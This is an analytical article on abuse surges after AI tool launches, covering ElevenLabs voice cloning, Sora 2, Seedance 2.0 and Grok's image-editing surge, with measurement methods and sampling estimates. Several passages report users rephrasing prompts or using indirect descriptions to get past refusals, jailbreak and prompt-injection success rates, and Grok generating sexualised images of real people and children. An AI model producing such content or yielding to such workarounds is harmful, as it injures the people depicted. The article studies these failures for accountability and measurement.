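# Misuse waves after the release of new generative AI models

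## What counts as a misuse wave, and why a release might start one

In July 2026, Meta switched off a new feature of its Muse Image tool that let users generate AI pictures of a person by mentioning that person's public Instagram account (Moon, 2026, *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*). The feature had lasted only days, and it quickly drew objections from around the world, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta removes controversial AI feature within days of launch*.

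Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video on request, and some people use them to cheat, harass or deceive. A release makes a model, or a new feature of one, available to people outside its developer. A misuse wave is a rise in abuse above its expected level that begins within days of a release and later falls at least partway back. The outcry over Meta's feature does not by itself establish that a misuse wave occurred, because people can object to what a tool makes possible before anyone has done it, and the number of complaints does not show how many abusive pictures were made.

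### Measuring a wave

The baseline, delay, peak and decline make the definition testable. The baseline is the amount of abuse that would have occurred in the same period without the release. It can't be observed, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the trend in the preceding weeks or from abuse of similar tools that did not change at the time. If A(t) is the abuse on day t and B(t) is the baseline for that day, the excess is A(t) − B(t). The delay is the number of days from the release until the excess is clearly larger than ordinary daily variation. The peak is the largest daily excess. It matters whether the peak is given as a number of cases or as a multiple of the baseline, because a rise from 2 cases to 20 and a rise from 2,000 to 20,000 are both tenfold. The decline is how long the excess takes to shrink, say to half its peak, and the level at which it settles.

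That level may be well above the baseline. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot at the centre of an image-editing surge in December 2025 and January 2026, still hosted sexualised fakes of famous women in June 2026, months after its maker, xAI, had promised to improve. Such findings need some care, though, because the total number of pictures on a platform can stay high after the number of new ones each day has dropped.

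Steady growth in abuse can look like a wave. If abuse of image tools grows by 10% a month all year, the month after any release will contain more abuse than the month before it, and a simple before-and-after comparison will show a "wave" every time. Including the trend in the baseline removes most of this error, and requiring that the excess later shrink removes more.

Another reason news coverage misleads is that journalists look hardest at a product when it is new. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* describes a 404 Media investigation in which the adult performer Vanniall and the journalist Samantha Cole each got Meta's Muse chatbot to produce sexual role-play modelled on themselves. Vanniall had started testing after hearing that some fans were using chatbots to practise conversations with her, which hints at real use outside the tests.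 The tests are evidence that the safeguards could fail, but not of how often strangers made them fail or whether that number was rising.

Media coverage can also cause abuse. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual fakes of real people, reports large spikes in activity on technical forums after media reports about tools such as DeepNude, an app that fabricated nude pictures from ordinary photographs. If abuse of a new model rises sharply a week after the release, on the day of a prominent news story, the story may have caused more of the abuse than the release did.

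### Kinds of release, and what the provider can still change

The provider of a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's own computers, keeps a good deal of control after launch. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the provider's options into five groups: blocking particular users, capping how often people use the model, filtering or removing some of its capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. Past shutdowns have been quick. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither model had been around long enough for other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once many businesses depend on a model.

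A provider that adds a feature to an existing product has all of these options, and it can also take the less drastic step of withdrawing the feature while keeping the product running, as Meta did in July 2026. But a feature added to a popular app can reach millions of people on its first day, without having to attract users first as a new product does.

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model. The provider of such a model gives up nearly everything on the list. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody adopt it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take copies down, which stops many casual misusers but not a determined person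 who has saved a copy or finds one elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything, and then share it as an "uncensored" model.

A leak puts the provider in much the same position, except that it did not choose the date and may not have prepared the model to run outside its own servers. The leaked copy lacks any filters that ran on those servers rather than inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which people use one company's leaked model to devise attacks on a second company's hosted model, until the second company has to withdraw its product. Bengio and colleagues consider this mechanism realistic for open weights in general, since attackers can study an open model freely and look for flaws that similar closed models share. So a wave that starts with one model may appear in the logs of another, and a researcher who watches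 only the released model would miss it.

### Safeguards, and why some arrive late

Safeguards are the refusal training, input and output filters, account checks and monitoring that a provider uses to prevent misuse. Any one of them fails some of the time, so providers stack them, a practice that Bengio and colleagues discuss as "defence-in-depth". OpenAI did this when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recounts that OpenAI reported filtering sexual material out of the training data, testing the model internally and bringing in outside testers. It blocked prompts with explicit content or celebrity names and filtered the finished images. Users had to register with a verified email address and state their intentions, and OpenAI could suspend suspicious accounts and kept updating the system in the background. Researchers later got some sexual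 content past these safeguards, but the paper reports no known evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 successfully and at scale to make intimate images of particular people. A release can therefore bring a striking new ability without a known wave of this kind of abuse.

Several of those layers can be in place on the first day, but others depend on seeing what people do with the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how this happened during the first two years of GPT-3, a language model that the company opened to outside developers in 2020. OpenAI had built its detection around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. It went on to stop hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had also capped the length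 of outputs early on because it feared long propaganda articles, but a pilot study then suggested that the cap had little effect on violations.

Refusal training also depends on experience. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model against it, as Bengio and colleagues explain, so they often respond late to new jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block). One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

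None of this guarantees that safeguards tighten with time, so a wave that depends on weak filters may continue even after the provider has had six months to fix them. OpenAI did change ChatGPT, which now answers requests for pictures of election interference with cartoon-like illustrations instead of realistic images. A reporter who tried it for Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) could not get a photorealistic version even on a second request. But in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated in October the tests they had run on six image generators in the spring, and only one company showed real improvement.

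### Breaking abuse into four factors

The total amount of abuse in any period is a product:

**abuse = users × share who try to misuse × attempts each × chance that an attempt succeeds**

"Attempts each" is the average among those who try, and the last factor is the fraction of all their attempts that produce something abusive. The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't explain a wave by itself, but anyone who claims that a release caused one has to say which factor changed. Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in abuse. If all four double, abuse rises sixteenfold.

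Publicity increases the number of users. OpenAI kept that number down for GPT-3 by starting with a private trial, and it also used rate limits to reduce the number of attempts.

Curiosity raises the share of a tool's users who try to misuse it. Rebecca Umbach and her colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images or recordings of real people. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share them without consent. Among those who had created them, the most common reasons were wanting to experiment with the technology or to show off, while 22% said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. The desire to experiment should rise when a new ability appears and fade as it becomes familiar.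 Grudges are not tied to a launch date, so if both motives are at work, abuse should fall only partway after the peak. The 3.2% should not be used in the equation as the share of a tool's users who try, because it is not tied to any launch or any one tool, includes sharing and threats, and depends on what people will admit in a survey.

New ability raises the last factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because a tool that cannot make realistic video cannot make a realistic abusive one. It may also raise the number of attempts, if each try becomes faster or cheaper. Untested filters raise the chance of success further, and repeated attempts add to their effect. If a filter lets through 5% of attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, a person who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one result (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A success rate therefore means little without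 the number of tries behind it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Bengio and colleagues chart the share of these attacks that succeed within ten attempts, measured shortly after each model's release. The share fell across the major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high.

The following numbers are invented. They describe one week's use of an imaginary image tool.

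| Invented case | Users | Share who try | Attempts each | Chance of success | Abusive images | Per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1 million | 1% | 5 | 10% | 5,000 | 5 |
| Ten times the users | 10 million | 1% | 5 | 10% | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ten times the users, half as many of them inclined to misuse | 10 million | 0.5% | 5 | 10% | 25,000 | 2.5 |
| Same users, weaker filters | 1 million | 1% | 5 | 40% | 20,000 | 20 |

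When users rise tenfold and misuse per user stays constant, total abuse rises tenfold even though nobody has become more abusive. The total measures the harm done to the people in the pictures, but it shouldn't be used to judge the tool or its users. The case with weaker filters produces fewer than half as many images as the tenfold case, yet it is the only one in which the tool has become easier to abuse. A researcher who counts abusive images but not users or attempts cannot tell these situations apart.

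### Three rival explanations

A rise in abuse after a release could come from growth in use, a shared trigger, or imitation. A shared trigger is one event that leads many people to act at about the same time without influencing one another. Imitation is abuse that occurs because people saw others do it. These explanations predict different timing.

If growth in use is the whole story, abuse follows ordinary use up and down, and abuse per user stays flat. It falls only when users leave. If the newcomers stay, the curve is a step and not a wave. (The extra abuse still counts as excess over the baseline, because without the release the newcomers would not have come.)

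A shared trigger should produce a jump in misuse within hours or days. The jump should appear at about the same time in countries and online communities that have no contact with each other, and before examples of the abuse have had time to circulate. Imitation needs those examples, so it starts slowly, speeds up as more people see them, and spreads from group to group.

Research on other kinds of online behaviour supports this contrast. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, studied daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos. Their model predicts that views peak suddenly, with little earlier growth, when attention comes from outside. If attention spreads by word of mouth, views should grow to a peak and then decline nearly symmetrically. The videos broadly fitted those patterns. The paper also illustrates them with internet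 searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Asian disaster of December 2004, whereas searches for a Harry Potter film built up before its release and then fell at a similar pace.

The film is an awkward comparison for AI releases. Its release was a dated public event, much like a model launch, yet the curve still looked like word of mouth because people knew the film was coming. An AI company that advertises a model for weeks could see a similar curve of interest. But people cannot abuse the model itself until they have access, so the period to examine is between the release and the peak. A peak on the second day suggests a shared trigger, while a climb over three weeks leaves more room for imitation.

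A release can also set off the first cases, with imitation then leading to more. In Crane and Sornette's model, a burst of activity with an outside cause fades more slowly if each person prompts others to act, so the speed of the decline might indicate how much imitation occurred. Simulations in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions* (2009), a reply to their paper, give reason to doubt that this works for a single burst, because the fitted rates of decline overlapped between supposedly distinct types of burst.

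The provider may end a misuse wave, a complication that mostly doesn't arise with YouTube views. When a company withdraws a feature or tightens a filter, abuse can drop overnight under any of the three explanations, so the drop reflects the company's decision and doesn't show why people misused the tool. For hosted models, the rise is therefore usually more informative than the decline. The decline is more informative for open-weight models than for hosted ones because, apart from removals by hosting sites, it reflects users' own choices.

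## Case reports from hosted voice, image and video tools

Several hosted tools have drawn reports of abuse within days of their release. ElevenLabs, a start-up whose software copies a person's voice from a short recording, opened a trial version to the public in January 2023. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, in September 2025. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released the video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. The table also covers Meta's short-lived Muse Image feature and two launches that drew fewer reports of abuse, DALL-E 2 and Vibes (Meta's feed of AI-generated video). Sora 2 has three rows because OpenAI responded to impersonation, false news and copyright complaints at different speeds.

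| Launch | Release date | First reported abuse | Kind of abuse | Published count | Provider's change | Days from release to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs voice cloning | 23 January 2023 | Day 6 | Celebrity voices speaking racist or violent text | None | Announced that free users would lose custom voices | 9 |
| Sora 2: impersonation | 30 September 2025 | Day 1 | Degrading or unauthorised videos of real people | None | Paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr.; promised actors better protection | 16; 20 |
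| Sora 2: false news | 30 September 2025 | Early October | Invented footage of police and protesters | 3 viral clips | No specific change announced | – |
| Sora 2: copyright | 30 September 2025 | Day 1 | Cartoon and game characters | None | Promised rights holders more control; tightened filters | 3; 8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 12 February 2026 | Day 1 | Film characters and actors' likenesses | None | Promised stronger safeguards | 4 |
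| Muse Image account mentions | July 2026 | Objections within days | AI pictures of Instagram users | None | Withdrew the feature | A few |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | No known large-scale use for intimate images | – | – | – | – |
| Vibes | September 2025 | None in the coverage of Sora's launch a week later | – | – | – | – |

The column of counts is almost empty. Without daily figures, nobody can calculate the excess over the baseline, find the peak or check that the abuse later declined, so none of these launches fully meets the definition of a misuse wave. The dates show how soon somebody noticed abuse and the provider reacted.

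The baseline is also hard to define for a new tool. Nobody could abuse Sora 2 before its release, so any abuse afterwards is a rise from zero. It would be more useful to compare that abuse with what the same people would have made that week using other tools, but none of the case reports includes this comparison.

### ElevenLabs, January 2023

ElevenLabs (2023) announced its trial version on Monday 23 January. The following Sunday, users of the anonymous forum 4chan posted cloned celebrity voices. Joseph Cox, who first reported the story for Vice's technology site Motherboard, described a voice like the actor Emma Watson's reading from *Mein Kampf* and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's making racist remarks about a congresswoman. Other clips were harmless. Cox could not prove which software had produced the clips, but one post with a wide selection of them also linked to ElevenLabs'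 trial. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) added that many posts mentioned the company and that some users claimed it had banned them.

The delay between release and abuse was six days if counted from ElevenLabs' announcement. But The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reported that the company seemed to have opened general access only on the weekend of the abuse, which would cut the delay to about a day. A delay that short would usually suggest that users were responding to a shared trigger rather than imitating each other. However, the forum's users were posting guides to the software as well as clips, so imitation could have begun that same weekend.

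ElevenLabs responded on Monday 30 January, saying that most people were using the software well but that it had seen an "increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". It was considering whether to require payment details or proof of identity, or to check each cloning request by hand. By Wednesday, nine days after the software's release, it had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, release a tool for detecting AI-generated audio and ban accounts that people reported for harmful content. The reports don't say when each measure took effect or whether the number of abusive clips fell afterwards.

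At first the software had almost no safeguards against abusive requests. The Verge's reporters cloned voices in seconds, had them utter threats and racist abuse, and found no limits on content. The chance that an attempt succeeded, one of the four factors, was probably close to 100%. Charging for custom voices does little to change that chance, but it affects the other factors by deterring casual users and making the remaining users easier to identify.

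The price was probably a weak deterrent. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, surveyed voice-cloning services and found that paid plans rarely cost more than $5 a month. A year after the 4chan episode, somebody used ElevenLabs' technology to fake President Biden's voice, according to an analysis by Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud. Fortune (2024) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that ElevenLabs traced the audio to an account and suspended it. This one serious case shows that abuse was still possible, but it is not enough to tell whether abuse had become rarer.

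The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the whole episode as a single entry, *Incident 508*, dated 30 January 2023 with four reports attached. An analyst who counted entries would record one incident however many clips 4chan users had made.

### Sora 2 and its launch safeguards

OpenAI had prepared much more thoroughly when it released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. At first, the free app ran only on Apple devices in the United States and Canada, and users needed an invitation. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes filters that checked the user's prompt, the frames of the finished video and a transcript of its sound. OpenAI blocked requests for public figures. Other real people could appear only through a "cameo", which they created by uploading a short video of their face and choosing who could use their likeness. Downloaded videos carried a visible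 moving watermark and hidden data about their origin.

The company also tested these filters against thousands of prompts designed to defeat them. The filters stopped between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category. They stopped 98.4% of sexual videos with a real person's likeness. If real attempts resembled the test, 100,000 attempts to make such videos would still produce about 1,600.

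Most of the later complaints about Sora 2 involved content that these high scores did not measure. The published results cover sexual content (with and without a real person's likeness), self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. They have no category for copyrighted characters or non-sexual impersonation, and none specifically for fake news footage.

### Sora 2: impersonation

Users misused real people's likenesses within hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network* (2025), reprinted from The Washington Post, reports that the YouTuber Justine Ezarik opened her cameo to everyone and asked people not to abuse it. An account soon posted a series of sexually suggestive clips of her, but the account disappeared before she saw it in her feed. She said she checked how people were using her face so that she could delete anything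 that crossed a line.

Ezarik had agreed to let strangers use her face, so the cameo setting had worked as OpenAI designed it. The setting controlled who could make the videos, but what they could show was mostly left to the filters and to her. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) presents the ability to review and delete such videos as a protection. It is one, but it also leaves the person in the videos with the daily work of reviewing and deleting them.

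Sora 2 users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission during the invitation-only period, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. Cranston took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October they published a joint statement with OpenAI and several talent agencies. The union said that OpenAI had apologised and committed to stronger protections.

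The block on public figures apparently didn't cover everyone who had died. The Washington Post's testers made fake footage of John F. Kennedy, and users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate called disrespectful. On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate announced a pause on depictions of King, as *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) recounts. OpenAI acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025).

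OpenAI took 16 days to act for King and 20 to reach an agreement over Cranston, and both had organisations to speak for them. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI cracked down on videos of King, Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers only after protests from family estates and an actors' union. Nobody has published equivalent figures for private people, who might have got a faster response through the app's reporting button, or no response at all.

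### Sora 2: false news footage

The best-known figure about Sora 2 is that it produced videos for 16 of 20 false claims in a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora*). The test took place on 14 October. All 20 claims had circulated in the preceding three weeks, and five had come from Russian influence operations. When Sora refused a request, the testers rephrased it up to twice. Sora produced videos for all five Russian claims, and 11 of the 16 videos came at the first attempt.

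The headline rate of 80% therefore allows up to three tries, and the rate for a single try was 55%. The rate also depends on which claims were tested. The testers left out six that centred on named public officials, because Sora's rules already barred videos of public figures. Had Sora been tested on those six and refused them all, the rate would have been 16 out of 26, or 62%. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to find what the rules miss, but 80% is then not the success rate for false political claims in general.

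The test also doesn't measure how many other users tried to make false news, since two analysts requested those 16 videos themselves. NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) has the same limitation. Its reporter easily made a video of President Nixon announcing that the moon landing was fake, and said it was unclear whether other users were finding similar loopholes.

Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that were shared as supposed proof that police had detained and pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters in early October. The videos drew millions of views across X, Instagram and TikTok, even though the Sora watermark was still visible. Because a few videos can reach so many people, counting videos could give a quite different picture of a misuse wave than counting views. Solomon Messing, a political scientist whom NPR interviewed, was less worried about such material. He recalled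 that researchers had panicked about deepfakes some years earlier, but that few of those videos had drawn much attention.

NewsGuard also reports that on 10 October its testers used an indirect description to get a lookalike of Ukraine's President Zelensky, whom Sora refused to depict by name. The same request failed from several accounts on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI may have blocked this workaround by then, but an inconsistent filter could produce the same result. Repeating the request every day from the launch would have shown which explanation was right.

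### Sora 2: copyrighted characters

Copyright complaints came fastest. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* described a feed full of cartoon and video-game characters. It appeared within a day of Sora 2's launch, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. Rights holders could ask OpenAI to remove their characters, but only case by case, which TheWrap considered an impossible amount of work for a studio.

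Whether these videos count as misuse is debatable. OpenAI told NPR that it knew about the copyrighted material and thought allowing it gave users more freedom, so someone who made a SpongeBob video on the first day was using the app in a way OpenAI had chosen to permit. The studios had good reason to object, but their complaint was largely with OpenAI's policy. The people who put Cranston in videos, by contrast, were breaking that policy.

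OpenAI changed that policy within days. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) reports that on Friday 3 October chief executive Sam Altman promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters. Altman's post, *Sora update #1*, compares the new approach to the permission system OpenAI already used for people's faces. By the eighth day, users were complaining that the filters had become too strict. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* found that Sora refused even Winnie the Pooh and the Steamboat Willie version of Mickey Mouse, both in the public domain.

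This is the clearest case in the group of a provider quickly cutting the success rate. It took eight days, compared with more than two weeks for King and Cranston. A company can block a list of fictional characters without considering much context, but a video of a real person may be a joke between friends or harassment, depending on who made it and why. Studios also have lawyers who watch for unauthorized use of their characters.

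Altman also wrote in the post that people were generating far more videos per user than OpenAI had expected, and that many of these were for very small audiences. Reporters could see the public feed, but if much of the activity took place elsewhere, their impressions of what people were making could be badly wrong in either direction.

### Use of Sora kept growing after the complaints

Monthly downloads of Sora peaked at more than three million in November 2025 and fell to about 1.1 million by February 2026, according to figures from the analytics company AppFigures cited by IBTimes UK. Most of the best-documented complaints came earlier, in the first three weeks of October, which suggests that abuse did not simply follow the number of new users.

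Tighter filters, fading curiosity or journalists moving on to other topics could explain the mismatch between downloads and complaints. We can't tell which from these figures, because downloads are a poor measure of how many people use an app and complaints don't reliably track abuse. At least some of the filters were still letting harmful content through in late November. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) describes a campaign group's tests using accounts registered to 13- and 14-year-olds. Futurism reports that the testers generated 22 harmful videos with four such accounts.

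The consumer group Public Citizen asked OpenAI in November 2025 to withdraw Sora 2. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026 and kept Sora 2 running until 26 April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that downloads had dropped by 45% by January. IBTimes UK's account of the closure mentions deepfakes but puts more weight on falling downloads and high costs, so the shutdown should not be counted as a delayed safeguard.

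### Seedance 2.0, February 2026

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, according to WDWNT's *ByteDance Improving IP Safeguards in AI Model*. Realistic clips soon spread online, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Disney sent a legal demand the next day, as Marketing-Interactive reports, and Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony followed. The studios' trade association also sent a letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

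By 16 February, ByteDance had promised to block famous characters and celebrity deepfakes, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026). The company gave no details at first, and the trade association replied that it needed "far more than general statements". ByteDance later stopped accepting real people's faces as a reference for videos, ForkLog reports. It then suspended the global launch planned for mid-March while its engineers worked on safeguards, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026).

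ByteDance could take that last step because it had released the model in stages. It could hold the model back from most potential users without taking anything away from those who already had access. The limited release didn't prevent the complaints, because a clip made in one country can spread to another the same day.

The legal letters are also hard to use as a measure of misuse. Disney accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of its characters. That allegation is about how the company built its model, and it could be true even if no user had ever made an infringing video. ForkLog quotes Rui Ma, a technology consultant, who suggested that ByteDance might have orchestrated the scandal to show off what the model could do, but the article gives no proof of this.

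### What the quieter launches did differently

Meta's Vibes is comparable to Sora 2 because both products offered a feed of short AI videos and let people make their own. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had launched Vibes inside its existing AI app about a week before Sora appeared. The early coverage of Sora mentions Vibes as a rival and doesn't describe it as a source of abuse, but this doesn't prove that nobody abused it.

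A built-in feed therefore can't be enough to cause a reported wave. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, because people who misused ElevenLabs shared their output on 4chan. Restricted access gave limited protection, since people began abusing Sora while it was still invitation-only. DALL-E 2 restricted access more heavily, through registration checks.

ElevenLabs' voice cloning and Sora were both free when the abuse began, which presumably made it easier, but the effect of price is hard to judge because none of the quieter launches provides a clean comparison with a paid tool. The overall strength of the safeguards doesn't clearly separate the launches that led to abuse from the quieter ones. ElevenLabs had almost no safeguards and Sora 2 had several layers, yet both were misused within days.

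In all the troubled launches, users could easily produce a particular person or character. ElevenLabs copied individual voices, Sora had cameos and cartoon characters, Seedance accepted photographs of faces, and the Muse Image feature worked from someone's Instagram account. When Sora came out, The Washington Post observed that Meta's and Google's video tools could produce realistic people, but that OpenAI had gone further in encouraging videos of specific ones. DALL-E 2 also fits this pattern, because OpenAI blocked celebrity names in its prompts.

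The hypothesis is plausible and would explain why the complaints came from people who recognised themselves or their property. But it rests on half a dozen launches, and it is easy to find a common feature in so few cases once the outcomes are known. The number of users is an obvious alternative explanation. Sora reached a million downloads in under five days, and a less popular tool with identical features might have attracted no attention.

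A better test would compare similar products released at the same time. Kuaishou, another Chinese company, unveiled the third version of its video model in the same month as Seedance 2.0. If researchers had sent both models the same requests and sampled public posts from each, they could have checked whether Seedance attracted more misuse or only more attention from lawyers.

### Why a list of cases gives no rate

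The table can't show whether most releases lead to a misuse wave. It lists four troubled launches, but reporters rarely cover launches that go smoothly, so the total number of launches could be five or four hundred.

To estimate the share of launches followed by abuse, a researcher would first have to list every launch in some period, using the companies' own announcements, and then look for abuse after each one. The search would have to be equally thorough for obscure and famous tools, and cover the same number of days after each launch. The table includes a few quiet cases alongside the notorious ones, which helps generate ideas about causes but isn't enough to estimate the rate.

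Journalists also contribute to the "abuse" they report. 404 Media remarked that journalists and users test the guardrails whenever a tool like Sora launches. Some early examples are therefore tests by people who intended no harm.

### How one event can dominate a total

Larger counts of incidents from the news have the same problems. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, went through 1,760 news reports from the first half of 2026 and identified 821 separate incidents. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that these involved at least 15,736 documented victims and about 3.46 million images, videos and audio files. Grok accounted for 87% of the files that the company could both count and attribute to a tool.

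Grok's 87% is a share of the files the company could attribute, not of all 3.46 million files or of the incidents. One incident can involve a single fake phone call or a huge number of images from one chatbot. The largest event therefore dominates a count of files, and the six-month total mostly reflects one tool.

Counting incidents hides the same event. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) gives 1,567 incidents for the whole of 2025, or about 784 per half-year. The 821 in the first half of 2026 are an increase of only about 5%. The share involving sexual imagery of adults without their consent, or of children, even fell slightly, from 20% to 17%. Anyone looking only at those figures would hardly guess that a huge surge of such imagery had taken place in the meantime. (The comparison assumes that the company defined an incident in the same way both times.)

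The number of recorded incidents also depends on whether victims report them. Resemble AI found 15 publicly reported cases of deepfake fraud against companies in the first half of 2026, and 14 of them appeared in only one publication. It suspects that companies keep quiet to avoid regulators and worried investors. If so, a wave of corporate fraud after the release of a voice-cloning tool could go mostly unreported.

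Events other than model releases can also cause a jump in misuse. According to Resemble AI's report on 2025, fakes typically followed major world events within hours. The three viral Sora clips about protesters appeared days after a release, but they also drew on an existing political argument.

Resemble AI has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and it published the 2026 count alongside a new detection product. The count shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but the underlying list of incidents is needed to check it. The definition of an incident can also change the result greatly. IdentifAI, another detection start-up, counted 3,165 incidents in March 2026, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. That is nearly four times as many in one month as Resemble AI found in six.

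## The Grok image-editing surge of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned along with the chatbot. Users could mention the account in a post and ask it to alter a picture, and it would reply publicly with the result. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in other users' photographs. Because the replies were public, outsiders could count them both during the surge and in an earlier period for comparison. Both counts are missing for ElevenLabs, Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0.

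### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 404 Media reports that Grok will undress women in photographs |
| August 2025 | xAI introduces "Spicy Mode", which allows sexual content |
| 17 December 2025 | Earliest successful request that journalists traced in the new trend |
| 27 December | Such requests become more common |
| 29 December (probably) | X launches a one-click feature for editing pictures |
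| 31 December | Elon Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | Requests peak at 199,612 in a day |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying users |
| 14 January | X says the account will no longer put real people in revealing clothing |

Sources disagree on several of these dates. TechSpot dates Spicy Mode to August, whereas The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, links it to an update in early November. Both dates are at least seven weeks before the surge, so the disagreement matters little here.

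The launch date of the editing feature matters more. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, which carries a Guardian story, and Newswav both give 29 December, but they were covering a later study of the images. Without an announcement from X or xAI to confirm it, the date could be a few days out.

The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for requests asking Grok to undress someone. It traced the recent trend to a request on 17 December, saw an increase on 27 December and found hundreds of requests by 30 December. If the new feature did launch on 29 December, the trend was growing before then. People could already make these requests by replying to a photograph and mentioning Grok.

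Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) write in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that the limit to paying users began on 8 January. Futurism gives 9 January. Time zones could explain the difference.

### The CCDH estimate and its sampling error

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a British non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. The group estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

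CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised and 101 to be sexualised images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 sexualised images of children. Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X, so one more or one fewer sexualised image of a child in the sample would have changed the second estimate by that amount.

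A different random sample would have given slightly different totals. If a share p of n sampled images falls into a category, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. The ranges below follow from that formula.

| Category | Images in sample | Share | 95% range for the share | Estimated total | 95% range for the total |
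|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised | 12,995 | 65.0% | 64.3–65.6% | 3.00 million | 2.97–3.03 million |
| Sexualised, showing children | 101 | 0.51% | 0.41–0.60% | 23,300 | 18,800–27,900 |

The margin of error is about 1% of the estimate for all sexualised images and 19% of the estimate for those of children. Even the low end of the range for children is close to 19,000 images. These ranges account only for random sampling error and assume that CCDH labelled every sampled image correctly.

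### What the estimate leaves out

CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model to judge the images, according to Red Hot Cyber. If the model mislabelled 5% of the sexualised images and 5% of the others, the true total would be about 3.08 million. The difference from the estimate of 3 million would be more than twice the sampling margin, but still small relative to the total.

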